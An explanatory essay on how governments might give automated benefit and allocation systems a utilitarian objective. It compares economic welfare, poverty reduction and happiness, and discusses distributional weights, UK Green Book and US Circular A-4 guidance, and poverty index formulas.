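# Welfare, poverty reduction and happiness as objectives for automated policy systems

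## What it means to give a policy system a utilitarian goal

An automated policy system is software that applies a rule to data about people to decide, or help officials decide, who gets public money, services or scrutiny. Governments use such systems to check eligibility for benefits, identify job seekers who may need extra help, find poor households for cash transfers and choose which claims to review. Many of these systems work by optimisation, in which designers specify an objective function that gives possible decisions a numerical score, and the software searches for the decisions that make the score as high or as low as possible.

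Utilitarianism is the moral theory that the right choice is the one with the best total consequences for people's welfare. A government that wants a utilitarian objective function has three main options. It can maximize economic welfare, which economists usually compute from what people consume. It can instead minimize poverty, or maximize happiness, which in policy mostly means how satisfied people say they are with their lives.

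### The parts of a system

Some systems are very simple. A 2015 law in Catalonia requires energy companies to maintain a minimum supply for customers who cannot pay and who meet criteria such as low income. Municipal staff used to gather the evidence by hand from several authorities, and by one estimate more than half of the eligible households missed out on this protection. The OECD's *Effective use of AI in Social Security* describes software that now fetches the data, applies the legal criteria and drafts the report for the energy company. The software makes no predictions, and the same inputs always give the same answer.

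Systems that ration something scarce usually have four parts: data on people, a prediction or effect estimate, an allocation rule and a budget. In Togo's Novissi programme, which sent emergency cash during the pandemic, a model used satellite images and mobile phone records to predict how well off each phone subscriber was. The allocation rule then directed a limited budget towards those predicted to be poorest. A weakness in one part can undo the benefits of another. About 15% of people lived in households without a phone, according to Devpolicy Blog's *Can better poverty prediction lead to better social protection?* (2026), and they risked exclusion however accurate the model became.

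Predicting how a person will fare, for instance whether they will still be out of work in a year, is different from estimating how much a grant or a course would change that outcome.

Fischer-Abaigar, Aiken and colleagues (2026), in *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems*, put the pieces into one formula. Each person has features x, which the ministry can see, and an outcome y, which it cares about but cannot see in advance. A policy π gives every set of features a probability, between 0 and 1, of receiving the resource. If the budget covers a share k of the population, the ministry's problem is to

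maximise E[u(y, π(x))] subject to E[π(x)] ≤ k,

where E is the average over the population. The function u contains the ministry's aim, since it assigns a value to each combination of outcome and decision.

Their example is a service for job seekers at risk of long-term unemployment. In it, u equals 1 when a person gets help and has an outcome y (say, months without work) at or above some cutoff, and 0 otherwise. The best rule under this u is to rank people by their estimated probability of reaching the cutoff and help them in that order until the places run out. This u does not measure whether the help works, so a course that taught nothing would score as well as one that found everybody a job.

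Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues also stress that the ministry chooses the data and the programme's capacity as well as the rule. Serving more people with a mediocre rule may do far more good than perfecting the rule for a programme that is too small.

### One budget and three aims

Suppose a ministry has $1 million and three proposals for spending it. The figures that follow are invented, and the poverty line is $10,000 a year.

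- Cash grants would give $1,000 to each of 1,000 people who live on $8,000 a year. Their life satisfaction, on a scale from 0 to 10, would rise by 0.1 for one year.
- Training would offer 200 places at $5,000 each to people who live on $12,000. Their consumption would rise to $15,000 for five years, and their life satisfaction by 0.2 over the same period.
- Mental health care would pay for 500 courses of therapy at $2,000 each. Patients' life satisfaction would rise by a full point for one year, and their incomes would stay the same.

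The ministry can score economic welfare by adding up the logarithms of people's consumption. Economists often use logarithms because they make an extra dollar count for more when the recipient is poorer. For poverty, the ministry can add up how far each poor person falls below the poverty line. For happiness, it can count WELLBYs, where one WELLBY is one point of life satisfaction for one person for one year.

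| Proposal | Economic welfare (gain in summed log consumption) | Poverty (fall in total shortfall) | Happiness (WELLBYs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash grants | 118 | $1,000,000 | 100 |
| Training | 223 | 0 | 200 |
| Mental health care | 0 | 0 | 500 |

Training scores highest on economic welfare, cash on poverty reduction and therapy on happiness. Training scores zero on poverty reduction because the trainees already live above the poverty line. Therapy changes how people feel without changing what they spend, so it raises neither of the money-based scores.

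When every option is a cash transfer, minimising poverty and maximising welfare can produce similar results. In *What Would it Cost to End Extreme Poverty?* (2026), transfers designed to minimise poverty produced only about 1% less welfare than welfare-maximising transfers on the same budgets. The choice of goal can matter much more when a programme affects several outcomes. In *(Machine) Learning What Policies Value* (2022), Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight studied PROGRESA, a large Mexican anti-poverty programme that affected consumption, child health and school attendance. They estimate that a policymaker who cared only about its effects on schooling should prioritise richer households, while one who cared only about health should prioritise indigenous households.

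### Bentham's calculus and what came after

Long before computers existed, Jeremy Bentham (1748–1832), the English philosopher who gave utilitarianism its classic form, set out a procedure for calculating the best policy in *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation*. He argued that the legislator's ends are pleasures and the avoidance of pains, so the legislator has to know how to value them. For one person, the value of a pleasure depends on its intensity, duration and certainty, and on how soon it will come. To judge an act, the legislator must also consider fecundity, the chance that more feelings of the same kind will follow, and purity, the chance that feelings of the opposite kind will not. When an act affects more than one person, the legislator must also consider its extent, the number of people affected.

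The legislator starts with one person and assigns a value to each pleasure and pain the act produces, first the immediate ones and then those that come later. Subtracting the total pain from the total pleasure shows whether the act is good or bad for that person. The legislator repeats this for everyone the act affects and adds up the results to determine whether the act tends to be good or bad for the whole community.

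Bentham thought it was enough to keep this procedure in view and follow it as closely as possible, without going through all of it before every law or judgment. An automated system does not have that latitude, because it computes its score for every applicant.

Later writers took the doctrine apart. The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Bernard Williams, in the introduction to *Utilitarianism and beyond* (1982), describe it as a combination of three claims:

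- Consequentialism: judge actions by the states of affairs they bring about.
- Welfarism: judge states of affairs only by the welfare of the people in them.
- Sum-ranking: compare states by adding up the individual welfares.

Each step discards information. Welfarism reduces everything known about n people to n numbers. Sum-ranking adds these into one total, which doesn't show who has how much. Consequentialism then judges actions and rules by that total, so who did what to whom matters only if it affects the total. Sen and Williams object that people count as individuals in this scheme no more than individual petrol tanks do in an analysis of national petrol consumption. For a programmer, though, this compression is a large part of the appeal, because an optimiser needs a single number to maximise.

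Total economic welfare and total happiness fit all three claims. Poverty reduction fits less well because, although it judges policies by their consequences and adds up the results, it leaves out gains to people above the poverty line and so is not a sum of everyone's welfare. A utilitarian can still defend it as a practical stand-in if the largest welfare gains per dollar are among the poor.

Bentham thought welfare was pleasure and the absence of pain, and he treated "profit", "advantage", "benefit" and "happiness" as names for pleasure or its causes. On that view, the three aims are attempts to measure the same thing. Philosophers today are divided among at least three accounts of welfare, and each aim relies on a different one.

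Economic welfare is based on the view that a person's life goes well to the extent that their preferences are satisfied. More consumption lets people get more of what they want, and the government does not have to judge whether they want the right things. A well-known objection is that people sometimes want things that harm them, or want things only because they lack information.

Happiness as a policy goal comes from hedonism, Bentham's view that welfare consists in how life feels from the inside. But life satisfaction measures are only loosely linked to that view, because they record people's judgements of their lives, and a person can judge a hard and often painful life to be a good one.

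A poverty line usually rests on a third idea, that certain goods, such as enough food and a decent home, make a life better whether or not the person desires or enjoys them. This account is the most suitable for people who have adapted to bad conditions. Sen and Williams mention the person under a severely oppressive regime who lacks the courage even to desire freedom, and whose desires are therefore a poor guide to what matters. However, someone in authority has to draw up the list of goods, and may include things that the people concerned do not care about.

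None of these accounts is generally accepted, and a ministry cannot wait until one is. When it chooses what to measure, it favors one account over the others.

### Advice and automatic rules

Officials used estimates of total welfare long before machine learning, but mostly as advice. In appraisal, analysts estimate the costs and benefits of several options, and someone else weighs the results and decides. *The Green Book* (2026), the UK government's manual for appraising spending, leaves objectives and decisions to others and notes that the government does not choose projects solely by their benefit-cost ratios.

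A minister who reads an appraisal can reject the best-scoring option because it would close the only clinic in a valley. But when the score is built into an allocation rule, money is assigned according to the score, so anything the formula omits counts for nothing unless a separate constraint protects it. Björkegren and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their own method, which treats every outcome outside the objective as one that nobody values.

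Sen and Williams noted that welfarism can be used just to assess how a society is doing, whereas utilitarianism is also a criterion for public action. Utilitarianism therefore presupposes a public agent that chooses states of affairs for everyone, and they doubted that a state needs a single decision-maker like this. Some utilitarians reply that their criterion may favour spreading decisions among many bodies. This is a fair point about constitutions, but it is less helpful for a benefits system that applies one formula to a whole country.

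Some systems fall between advice and full automation. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions is testing a machine learning model that picks out claims for Universal Credit, the country's main working-age benefit, for staff to review. The department told IBTimes UK that staff still make every decision (*DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews*), but the model's objective affects which claims they review. New Zealand may go further, because a bill its government introduced in May 2026 would permit automated decisions on any benefit, according to a Green Party statement opposing it, *Government clears the way to automate decisions about people's survival* (2026).

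### Why code needs a stated aim

Diane Coyle, a professor of public policy at Cambridge, argued in a column for Project Syndicate that politics leaves room for fudges that disguise trade-offs, whereas "computer code requires clarity". She also described most designers of algorithms as utilitarians, who believe that once we know what is good we can maximise it.

Coyle's essay for Brookings, *The tensions between explainable AI and good public policy*, makes the argument more fully. Many policies have no explicit aim because they began as compromises between people who wanted different things. Coyle does not regard this as a defect. People who disagree about whether prison is for retribution or rehabilitation can still agree on sentencing guidelines. A government can set criteria for emergency business loans without settling whether the loans should go to firms with the most employees or those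 most likely to repay. But a machine learning system needs a precise objective. To automate the loan decisions, somebody must choose between saving jobs and maximising repayments, or fix a weight for each.

Coyle's main case is the algorithm that produced British school grades when the pandemic stopped exams. Teachers had sent in expected grades and a ranking of their pupils. The algorithm gave most weight to matching the grades that each school had received in earlier years, so it marked down strong pupils at schools with weak records. It left out small classes because they had too few observations, which spared many pupils at affluent private schools. The policy was meant to prevent grade inflation, but nobody had said so publicly beforehand. Holding each school to its past results conflicted with treating each pupil fairly, and after a few days of uproar the government dropped the algorithm's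 results and used the teachers' grades.

Explaining more about how a model works would not have resolved that conflict. In *"Explaining" machine learning reveals policy challenges*, Coyle and Weller (2020) argue that some of the hardest problems lie in the trade-offs that become apparent when an organisation has to state its objectives, rather than in the technology.

Some scholars welcome making a policy's aims explicit. They argue that a government can then give an algorithm a narrower task, such as predicting reoffending on the condition that equal shares of different groups get bail, and still do better than human judges. Coyle accepts that this openness might be healthy in the long run, but expects it to be uncomfortable and doubts that it can settle political conflict where people already distrust the police or the benefits office.

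The argument that code needs a precise objective seems right, but that objective need not be the aim of the policy. A ministry can ask for the most accurate predictions possible without saying what they are for. Rosenfeld and Xu (2026), in *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning*, show that this is still a choice of values. Maximising accuracy is mathematically the same as maximising a particular social welfare function (a formula that combines everyone's welfare into one score for society). That function gives everyone equal weight and sets a person's welfare at 1 if the model classifies them correctly and 0 if it does not, which few people would defend as a theory of the good.

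A school might train a model to predict which pupils extra tuition will help to pass a final exam. Maximising the model's accuracy leaves out how the benefits are spread and how much passing matters to each pupil.

A programme's unstated aim can also differ from its apparent one. Björkegren and colleagues estimated how much different households gained from PROGRESA, then worked out which values would make the programme's actual ranking of households the best one. Indigenous households ranked higher, but they gained so much more from the programme that the ranking was consistent with valuing a given benefit to them 11.7% less than the same benefit to other households. The method recovers values that would fit the decisions, which may not be the values officials had in mind.

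### Where things stand in 2026

Governments have automated a good deal of welfare administration without giving the software a welfare objective. The OECD finds that its members' social programmes use AI mainly to support clients, handle back-office work and detect fraud, and that predictive uses, such as finding people who miss out on benefits, are not yet common. Employment services are further along. Half of them use AI, most often to match people with vacancies, and some use it to identify people at risk of long-term unemployment.

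These systems have narrower objectives than welfare. Models that target aid, such as the proxy means test, are built to predict poverty accurately. The proxy means test predicts a household's consumption from facts such as its housing and assets. Devpolicy Blog warns that average accuracy can rise while the same households keep being missed. Other systems look for money paid out in error. The Department for Work and Pensions says the purpose of its *Universal Credit Advances Model*, which scores requests for early payments, is to prevent fraud. *States are betting on AI to catch SNAP errors* (Marketplace, 2026) reports that American states are spending millions of dollars on AI to catch mistakes in food stamp applications because they face federal penalties if their error rates are too high.

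In *Aligned with Whom?*, Korinek and Balwit (2022) call a system directly aligned if it pursues its operator's goals, and socially aligned if its goals take into account the welfare of everyone it affects. A fraud model that counts only overpayments may be directly aligned with its department, but it is not socially aligned, because its objective omits the effect of a wrongly delayed payment on the claimant. So far, explicit welfare objectives seem to appear mostly in research, such as the simulations of cash transfers in Ethiopia by Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues.

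Korinek and Balwit divide delegating a goal into three steps, which are determining the goal, conveying it to the system, and getting the system to act on it correctly. For a ministry with a utilitarian aim, the first step takes the most work. The ministry has to define economic welfare, poverty and happiness as quantities, find ways to measure them, and decide how to add gains and losses across people who start from very different positions. Next it should compare what the three aims would choose, since a choice between them matters less where they agree. It can then turn one of them into an allocation rule, after which it has to monitor what happens to the measure once the software optimises it and people respond. Throughout, it needs to know who may set the goal and which rights and limits the goal may not override.

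## Defining economic welfare

To compute economic welfare, economists usually measure what each person consumes and convert it into utility, a number meant to represent how well off that consumption makes the person. They then add up everyone's utility. Before a ministry can maximise that total, it has to decide whose consumption counts, over what period, how to treat people who share a household, and which formula converts pounds into utility. Any of these decisions can move money from one group to another.

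### Whose consumption, and over what period

The UK government's Green Book defines a proposal's social value as its value to UK residents. This covers the whole population, not only taxpayers, but excludes people abroad. An automated system can count a much smaller group without anyone having chosen that limit. If its data cover only people who already claim a benefit, a gain to someone who never applied adds nothing to the score.

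Consumption is usually a better guide than income because people save and borrow. A student and a plumber between jobs may both have almost no income this month and still live fairly comfortably. For people who cannot borrow, the length of the measurement period matters a great deal. With logarithmic utility, having £1,000 to spend one month and £3,000 the next is only as good as having a steady £1,732 a month, which is £268 less than the average. A system that used annual totals would miss this loss and treat the person as no worse off than someone with a steady £2,000. If it used a single month instead, it would badly underestimate or overestimate their welfare, depending on the month.

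### People who share a household

Utility belongs to individuals, but surveys and benefit records mostly describe households. The Green Book addresses this with equivalisation, which adjusts a household's income for the number of adults and children living on it. The modified OECD scale, which is commonly used, counts the first adult as 1, each further adult as 0.5 and each child under 14 as 0.3. A couple with two children under 14 therefore counts as 2.1 adults, and an income of £42,000 a year gives them the same standard of living as a single person on £20,000.

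The ministry must also decide whether that family counts once or four times. A grant of £1,000 raises the family's income by 2.4%, and it does the same for a single person on £42,000. With logarithmic utility, equal percentage gains in income are equal gains in utility, so the two grants score the same if the ministry counts households. If it counts people, the grant to the family scores four times as much. The equivalence scale makes no difference here, because dividing both the grant and the income by the same number leaves the gain at 2.4%. It does matter for the steeper utility functions described below.

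Both methods assume that household members share equally. Where a husband keeps most of the money, his wife can be poor even if the household is not counted as poor, and a system that relies on household records cannot identify her as poor.

### From consumption to utility

The standard formula rests on one assumption. When a person's consumption rises by 1%, the value to them of one more pound falls by about η%, and η (the Greek letter eta) is the same for rich and poor. Write u(c) for the utility of consuming c, and u′(c) for marginal utility, the value of a little more consumption. In symbols, the assumption is

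c × u″(c) / u′(c) = −η.

The functions that satisfy this equation all have u′(c) = c^(−η), multiplied by a constant that only sets the units. Integrating gives utility itself:

u(c) = c^(1−η) / (1−η) when η is not 1, and u(c) = log c when η = 1.

The second case is separate because the first formula would divide by zero there. It uses the logarithm because that is the function whose slope is 1/c. At η = 0, utility equals consumption, and a pound counts the same whoever receives it. Above η = 1, the formula produces negative numbers, but this doesn't affect the ranking of policies while the population stays the same, because the ranking depends only on differences in utility.

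An extra pound for someone who consumes c is worth (average ÷ c)^η times as much as an extra pound for someone at the average.

| Person's consumption | η = 1 | η = 1.3 | η = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter of the average | 4 | 6.1 | 8 |
| Half the average | 2 | 2.5 | 2.8 |
| The average | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Twice the average | 0.5 | 0.41 | 0.35 |
| Four times the average | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.13 |

By these figures, a transfer can raise total welfare even if most of it is lost on the way. When η is 1, taking £1 from someone at the average to give to someone on a quarter of it raises total welfare if more than 25p reaches the recipient. When η is 1.5, the threshold is 12.5p.

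One problem with programming the table as a set of multipliers is that they hold only for small amounts. Suppose average consumption is £30,000 and a person on £7,500 receives a grant of £7,500. At η = 1, multiplying the grant by 4 values it at £30,000. The formula itself gives a gain of only about £20,800, because each extra pound is worth less to the person than the one before.

The second is that the formula is extremely sensitive at low levels of consumption, where data errors are common. If a clerk types £300 for someone who consumes £30,000, the multiplier jumps from 1 to 100 at η = 1 and to 1,000 at η = 1.5, and an optimiser will send money to that person first. A recorded zero makes the multiplier infinite. Designers can prevent this by setting a floor for consumption, but the choice of floor then strongly affects how the system ranks the poorest people.

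### Willingness to pay

Many things governments provide, such as shorter journeys or cleaner air, are not counted in anyone's consumption. Cost-benefit analysis values them by how much money people would give up to have them. Analysts infer this from surveys or from people's choices, such as how much more they pay for a house on a quiet street. They then add up the amounts and subtract the costs.

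Willingness to pay depends on how much money people have. If a small improvement adds v to a person's utility, and an extra pound adds λ, the most they would pay for the improvement is v/λ. Richer people have a lower λ. With logarithmic utility, someone with four times another person's consumption will pay four times as much for the same gain in utility. An unweighted sum of willingness to pay therefore counts the richer person's gain as four times as valuable.

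Distributional weights correct for this. An analyst multiplies each person's willingness to pay by a figure proportional to λ, which cancels the division and recovers v. For example, suppose a council can pay for either a bus route or a rail link. The two cost the same and each serves 1,000 people, and the national median income is £30,000.

- The bus passengers live on £15,000 and would each pay £100 a year for the route.
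- The rail passengers live on £60,000 and would each pay £300 a year for the link.

Without weights, the rail link ranks higher, at £300,000 to the bus route's £100,000. With weights based on η = 1.3, the bus route ranks higher, at about £246,000 to £122,000. The ranking changes once η passes 0.79, which is below all the estimates the UK Treasury cites.

Economists who prefer unweighted sums argue that if a project's benefits are worth more money than its costs, the winners could compensate the losers and still come out ahead. They conclude that the government should choose the projects with the largest totals and leave redistribution to taxes and welfare payments, which can do it more cheaply than projects chosen for that purpose. This is a serious argument, but the winners usually don't compensate the losers. It has a bigger problem for the systems that concern a welfare ministry, because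 these systems distribute the welfare payments, and nobody else can correct their effects at a later stage.

Income weights can also correct for differences in income twice. Governments often value a given reduction in the risk of death at one national figure for everybody, although poorer people would pay less than that figure and richer people more. The single figure therefore already works as a kind of income weight. An analyst who applies income weights as well will overstate the gains to poor people, at least if poor people don't also pay for the policy.

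### Official weights in Britain and America

The Green Book of February 2026 contains a formula for the welfare weight of a group:

weight = (national median income ÷ the group's median income)^1.3.

The UK government allows analysts to give more weight to costs and benefits that fall on poorer groups. A group's weight is the national median income divided by the group's median income, raised to the power η. Both incomes are equivalised, meaning adjusted for household size and composition. The government took its value for η, 1.3, from a review of international evidence. A group whose median income is a quarter of the national figure therefore gets a weight of about 6.1. The government expects analysts to estimate the effects on each group's welfare where redistribution is an objective or the effects on different groups are very large. Whenever they present a weighted figure, they must show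 the unweighted one beside it.

The formula gives one weight to a whole group, which can be inaccurate. For example, a group of three people who live on £10,000, £20,000 and £60,000 has a weight of 1 in a country where the median is £20,000. Their individual weights are 2.46, 1 and 0.24, which average 1.23, so the group formula undervalues an equal payment to all three by about a fifth. An automated system that holds individual records can avoid this error, but it then depends on each record being right.

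The Treasury also uses η to compare benefits now with benefits later. If people in the future will be richer, an extra pound will be worth less to them. With consumption growing at 2% a year and η at 1, the value of a pound falls by 2% a year. HM Treasury's *Discounting* (2026) adds 0.5% for impatience and 1% for the risk of catastrophe, which gives an annual discount rate of 3.5%. Health gains have a lower rate of 1.5%, on the grounds that an extra year of life does not lose value as incomes rise.

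So in February 2026 the government used two values of η, 1.3 for comparing rich and poor people alive today and 1.0 for comparing the present with the future. The discounting guidance lists two estimates higher than the 1.0 it adopts. Layard and colleagues estimated η at 1.3 in *The marginal utility of income* (2008), using surveys of how happiness varies with income, and Groom and Maddison (2018) estimated it at 1.5 by pooling several methods.

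A higher η gives more weight to benefits for poor people today, but when used in discounting it gives less weight to benefits for future generations, who are likely to be richer than us. If the Treasury had put 1.3 into the discounting formula and changed nothing else, the discount rate would have been 4.1%, and a benefit of £100 in 30 years' time would have been worth £30 today instead of £36.

In *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, an independent report commissioned by the Treasury, Freeman and Groom (2026) recommended ending the mismatch by setting η at 1.25 for both. They put the plausible range at 1 to 1.5. At 1.25, a pound to someone on a quarter of the median income is worth about 5.7 times a pound to someone on the median. They also advised the government to expect slower growth of 1.5% a year and to allow for rare economic disasters, so their discount rate was lower despite the higher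 η. For the largest projects, they recommended calculating the effect on welfare explicitly, since a single rate suits only modest changes.

HM Treasury changed the Green Book's approach to discounting on 28 October 2026. Ministers cut the headline rate to 3% and accepted 15 of the review's 23 recommendations in full and five in part, according to the University of York (2026), where Freeman works.

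The Green Book's rule on benefit-cost ratios may be its most awkward part for a programmer. Officials can calculate this ratio, which divides a proposal's benefits by its costs, but they must not reject a proposal because its ratio falls below some threshold. A proposal with a ratio below 1 may still be good value if its main benefits are hard to express in money. Officials should use the ratio only to compare different ways of meeting the same objective. An algorithm that chose between a training place and a rent grant by picking the higher ratio would go against this Treasury guidance, because the two serve different objectives.

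The rule exists partly because officials kept relying on benefit-cost ratios. HM Treasury's *Green Book Review 2025 one year on* (2026) lists continued over-emphasis on these ratios as one of six problems that the review set out to fix. Regional leaders had long complained that the Green Book held back investment outside London and the south-east. Leaving benefits unweighted could contribute to that pattern, because people in richer places will pay more for the same improvement, but the review concentrated on other causes, such as too little attention to the needs of particular places.

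In the United States, the equivalent manual for regulations is Circular A-4, issued by the White House's Office of Management and Budget. In the 2003 version, the office asked agencies to describe who gains and loses but gave them no income weights to apply to the totals. In November 2023 it revised the circular to allow weights and suggested an η of 1.4. With that value, a dollar to someone on a quarter of the median income counts as much as about seven dollars to someone on the median income. On 31 January 2025 President Trump ordered the office to revoke the revision and bring back the 2003 version.

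Distributional weights still have supporters. *Distributional weighting in benefit-cost analysis is practical and effective*, a research paper from the think tank Equitable Growth, argues that many federal agencies could apply them and that they would counter a bias against people on low incomes. The administration changed in the fifteen months between the revision and its withdrawal, but the research on η cannot have changed much. A ministry that builds a weight into software should therefore expect a later government to want a different one.

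### Reading weights back from existing policy

A government that never publishes a weight still makes choices that imply one. Groom and Maddison, for example, inferred one of their estimates of η from the British income tax, assuming that Parliament designed it so that everybody gives up the same amount of utility. If η were 1, a flat percentage would achieve this, because everyone would lose the same amount of log consumption. The actual tax takes a larger percentage from higher incomes, which implies an η above 1. Using such an estimate to design new policy is somewhat circular, since the ministry would partly be copying the values of an old one.

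Björkegren and colleagues' work on PROGRESA does something similar for a programme that ranks households. They write the value of enrolling a household as

welfare weight × (a × gain in consumption + b × gain in child health + c × gain in school attendance).

The welfare weight can vary with the household's characteristics, such as whether it is indigenous, and a, b and c are the values placed on the three outcomes. Mexico introduced the programme first in a randomly chosen set of villages, so the researchers could compare households that had it with similar households that did not. They used machine learning to estimate how much different kinds of household gained. From these estimates and the programme's ranking, they inferred the weights.

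The estimated gains are needed to tell whether a household ranks high because it would benefit a lot or because the programme favours it. Suppose a programme gives equal rank to two households, one that would gain $120 and one that would gain $100. This ranking implies that a dollar of benefit to the first household counts as much as 83 cents of benefit to the second. This is how indigenous households could rank higher in PROGRESA and still have a lower implied weight than others.

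A ministry could run this check on its present rules before automating them. If it disliked the weights it found, it could set different ones and rank people again. But any error in the estimated gains distorts the weights. In the example above, if the first household's true gain were also $100, the apparent bias against it would be due to measurement error. Officials also set PROGRESA's eligibility rules before the trial had produced results, so they could not have known which households would gain most.

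### Where consumption and choice mislead

Measures of willingness to pay use people's choices as evidence of what is good for them, but this evidence is sometimes poor. People take out loans they don't understand and stay on whatever energy tariff they started with. Benefit claims are an especially risky guide for an automated system. A model that treated missing claims as a lack of demand would have underestimated how much the Catalan households who missed out on energy protection wanted heating.

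Defenders of the approach usually answer that analysts should rely on choices people make when they are well informed and have real alternatives. This helps, but somebody then has to decide which choices qualify, and that brings back some of the official judgement that the method was supposed to avoid. A more practical answer is that the alternative to trusting people's choices is often trusting an official's, and the official knows less about their lives. I find this fairly convincing

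 for cash grants, where a mistake costs the family something it can usually put right next month, and less so for choices that are hard to reverse.

Amartya Sen objects that people who have lived with hardship for a long time may lower their hopes to fit it, and then neither their wants nor their complaints show how badly off they are. In *Commodities and Capabilities* (1985), he cites a health survey from Singur, near Calcutta, in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. In the survey, 48.5% of widowers described their health as poor or indifferent, but only 2.5% of widows did, although widows had a particularly hard position in Indian society.

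Adaptation distorts some measures more than others. A mother who has never seen a girl finish school may be willing to pay very little for her daughter's education. Distributional weights will not correct this, because they adjust for her lack of money and not for what she has learned to expect. The utility formula is less affected because it uses her consumption and ignores how she feels about it, so it gives a high value to an extra pound for her even if she says she is content. However, it also ignores her contentment when she has a good reason for it.

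Another weakness of the formula is that it applies the same curve to everybody. The econometrician Charles Manski objected in 2025 that planners assume people's preferences are alike when they differ. This assumption can cause a large loss of welfare. Suppose a ministry can offer parents either childcare or a travel pass, and that 60% of parents would get 10 units of welfare from childcare and 4 from the pass, while the other 40% would get 2 from childcare and 8 from the pass. Giving everyone childcare yields an average of 6.8 units, giving everyone the pass yields 5.6, and letting parents choose yields 9.2.

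Choice is a good remedy where the ministry can offer it, but the ministry still has to decide how to divide a budget between people whose curves differ. In 1944 the economist Abba Lerner showed that an equal division gives the highest expected total welfare if extra money matters less to everyone as they get richer and the government has no idea who gets more out of it. This justifies using a common curve when nobody can observe the differences between people, but not when the ministry already has those differences on file. For example, a claimant who uses a wheelchair may spend a large part of their income on equipment and taxis, and a formula that counts this spending as ordinary consumption will rank them as better off than they are.

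## Defining poverty and choosing which poverty measure to minimise

A ministry that aims to reduce poverty needs a poverty line, though not a utility curve. It also has to decide whose resources to compare with the line, whether to measure those resources as consumption or income, and how to combine everyone's shortfall into a single number, called a poverty index. The choice of index attracts little public debate, but it can determine whether software sends money to the poorest people or to those just below the line.

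### Setting the line

The best-known poverty line is the World Bank's international line of $3.00 per person per day, adjusted for price differences so that it buys roughly the same amount in every country. To set it, the Bank converted the national poverty lines of 23 low-income countries into comparable dollars and took the median, Burkina Faso's $3.04, which it rounded to the nearest ten cents (World Bank, *June 2025 Update to Global Poverty Lines*, 2025). Poor countries usually set their own lines by pricing the food that people there eat and adding an allowance for other needs, such as clothing and shelter.

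The previous line was $2.15. When the Bank replaced it, its estimate of the number of people in extreme poverty in 2022 rose from 713 million to 838 million. The campaign group ONE (2025), in *Poverty's meteoric rise*, called this an increase on paper, because nobody's life had changed. The new line was about 40% higher, much more than price changes can explain. Poor countries had adopted better surveys, which picked up more consumption, and had raised their national poverty lines accordingly. The revision added 111 million people to the count in sub-Saharan Africa and removed 45 million in South Asia, where India had new survey data. A system that shared out aid by the number of poor people would therefore have moved money between continents.

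The World Bank also publishes lines of $4.20 and $8.30, which are typical of lower-middle-income and upper-middle-income countries. About 3.8 billion people lived below the $8.30 line in 2022. The Bank recommends using a country's national line, rather than any of the Bank's own lines, to choose who should get help within that country.

Many richer countries use a relative line, such as 60% of median income, which rises as the country gets richer. An optimiser that controls taxes as well as benefits could reduce measured poverty by taxing people in the middle. The tax would lower the median and the line with it, so some poor people would stop counting as poor without receiving anything. The ministry can prevent this by fixing the line in advance for the period the software is planning.

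### Measuring what people have

Surveys in poor countries usually measure consumption, including the food that families grow for themselves. A farmer who sells very little may have almost no income and still eat fairly well. Benefits agencies in richer countries tend to use income, because employers and tax offices keep records of what people earn but not of what they spend.

Two surveys that both measure consumption may not be comparable. India's older surveys asked people about their consumption over the past 30 days. The newer ones ask about the past 7 days for perishable food, the past year for five rarely bought items and the past 30 days for everything else. People report more consumption under the new method, so fewer fall below a given poverty line. To show a trend, the World Bank had to recalculate its earlier figures, and it now estimates that extreme poverty in India fell from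 16.2% in 2011–12 to 2.3% in 2022–23. A programmer who takes a poverty line from one survey and consumption data from another may introduce an error larger than the policy's effect.

Poverty measures usually divide household consumption by the number of people in the household. This makes large families look poorer than the modified OECD scale does. If a couple with two young children consume $10 a day, they have $2.50 each and rank below a single adult on $4. The OECD scale counts the family as 2.1 adults, so they have the equivalent of $4.76 per adult and rank above the single adult.

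Assuming that household members share equally can bias the poverty rate in either direction, while it can understate the poverty gap but never overstate it. Suppose a couple consume $5 a day between them and the poverty line is $3 per person. Under equal sharing, each consumes $2.50, so both are poor and their shortfalls add up to $1.00. If the man actually consumes $3.20 and the woman $1.80, only she is poor, but her shortfall is $1.20. Few surveys measure each person's consumption, so a ministry usually cannot correct for this.

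### Turning shortfalls into one number

Most official poverty measures are cases of a formula that Thorbecke, Foster and Greer (1984) published in *A Class of Decomposable Poverty Measures*, generally known as the Foster-Greer-Thorbecke formula. For a population of n people and a poverty line z, it is

P = (1/n) × Σ ((z − y) / z)^m,

where y is a person's consumption and the sum covers only people below the line. The fraction is the person's shortfall as a share of the line, and the exponent m sets how much more a large shortfall counts than a small one.

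- When m is 0, every poor person counts as 1, and P is the poverty rate.
- When m is 1, each person counts in proportion to their shortfall, and P is the poverty gap as a share of the line.
- When m is 2, the formula squares each shortfall, so someone twice as far below the line counts four times as much. Economists call this the squared gap.

As m rises further, the measure depends more and more on the very poorest person.

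An invented example shows how much the exponent matters. Five people live on $1.20, $2.40, $2.85, $5 and $9 a day, the poverty line is $3, and a ministry has $0.75 a day to give away.

| | Poverty rate | Poverty gap | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any transfer | 60% | 0.17 | 0.081 |
| $0.75 shared by the two people nearest the line | 20% | 0.12 | 0.072 |
| $0.75 to the poorest person | 60% | 0.12 | 0.033 |

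To minimise the poverty rate, the ministry should help the two people nearest the line and leave the poorest person on $1.20. It should give everything to the poorest person if it wants to minimise the squared gap. Both options reduce the poverty gap by the same amount.

Amartya Sen objected to the rate before this formula existed. In *Poverty*, Sen (1976) proposed a new measure because he thought the usual ones failed elementary tests. One test, monotonicity, requires measured poverty to rise when a poor person's income falls. Another, the transfer test, requires it to rise when a poor person's money goes to someone richer. The rate fails both because it stays the same however far people sink below the line. The squared gap passes both, while the poverty gap, as Sen noted, passes the monotonicity test but fails the transfer test, since moving a dollar from one poor person to a slightly less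 poor one leaves the total shortfall unchanged.

These failures matter more when a ministry uses the index to decide who gets money. Bourguignon and Fields (1990), in *Poverty Measures and Anti-Poverty Policy*, worked out how best to spend a fixed budget if the government knows everybody's income and can pay each person any amount. To minimise the poverty rate, it should lift the richest of the poor to the line first and work downwards until the money runs out. With any exponent above 1, it should raise the poorest person to the level of the next poorest, then raise both together, and so on. With an exponent of exactly 1, every division of the money is equally good as long as it all goes to the poor and lifts nobody above the line.

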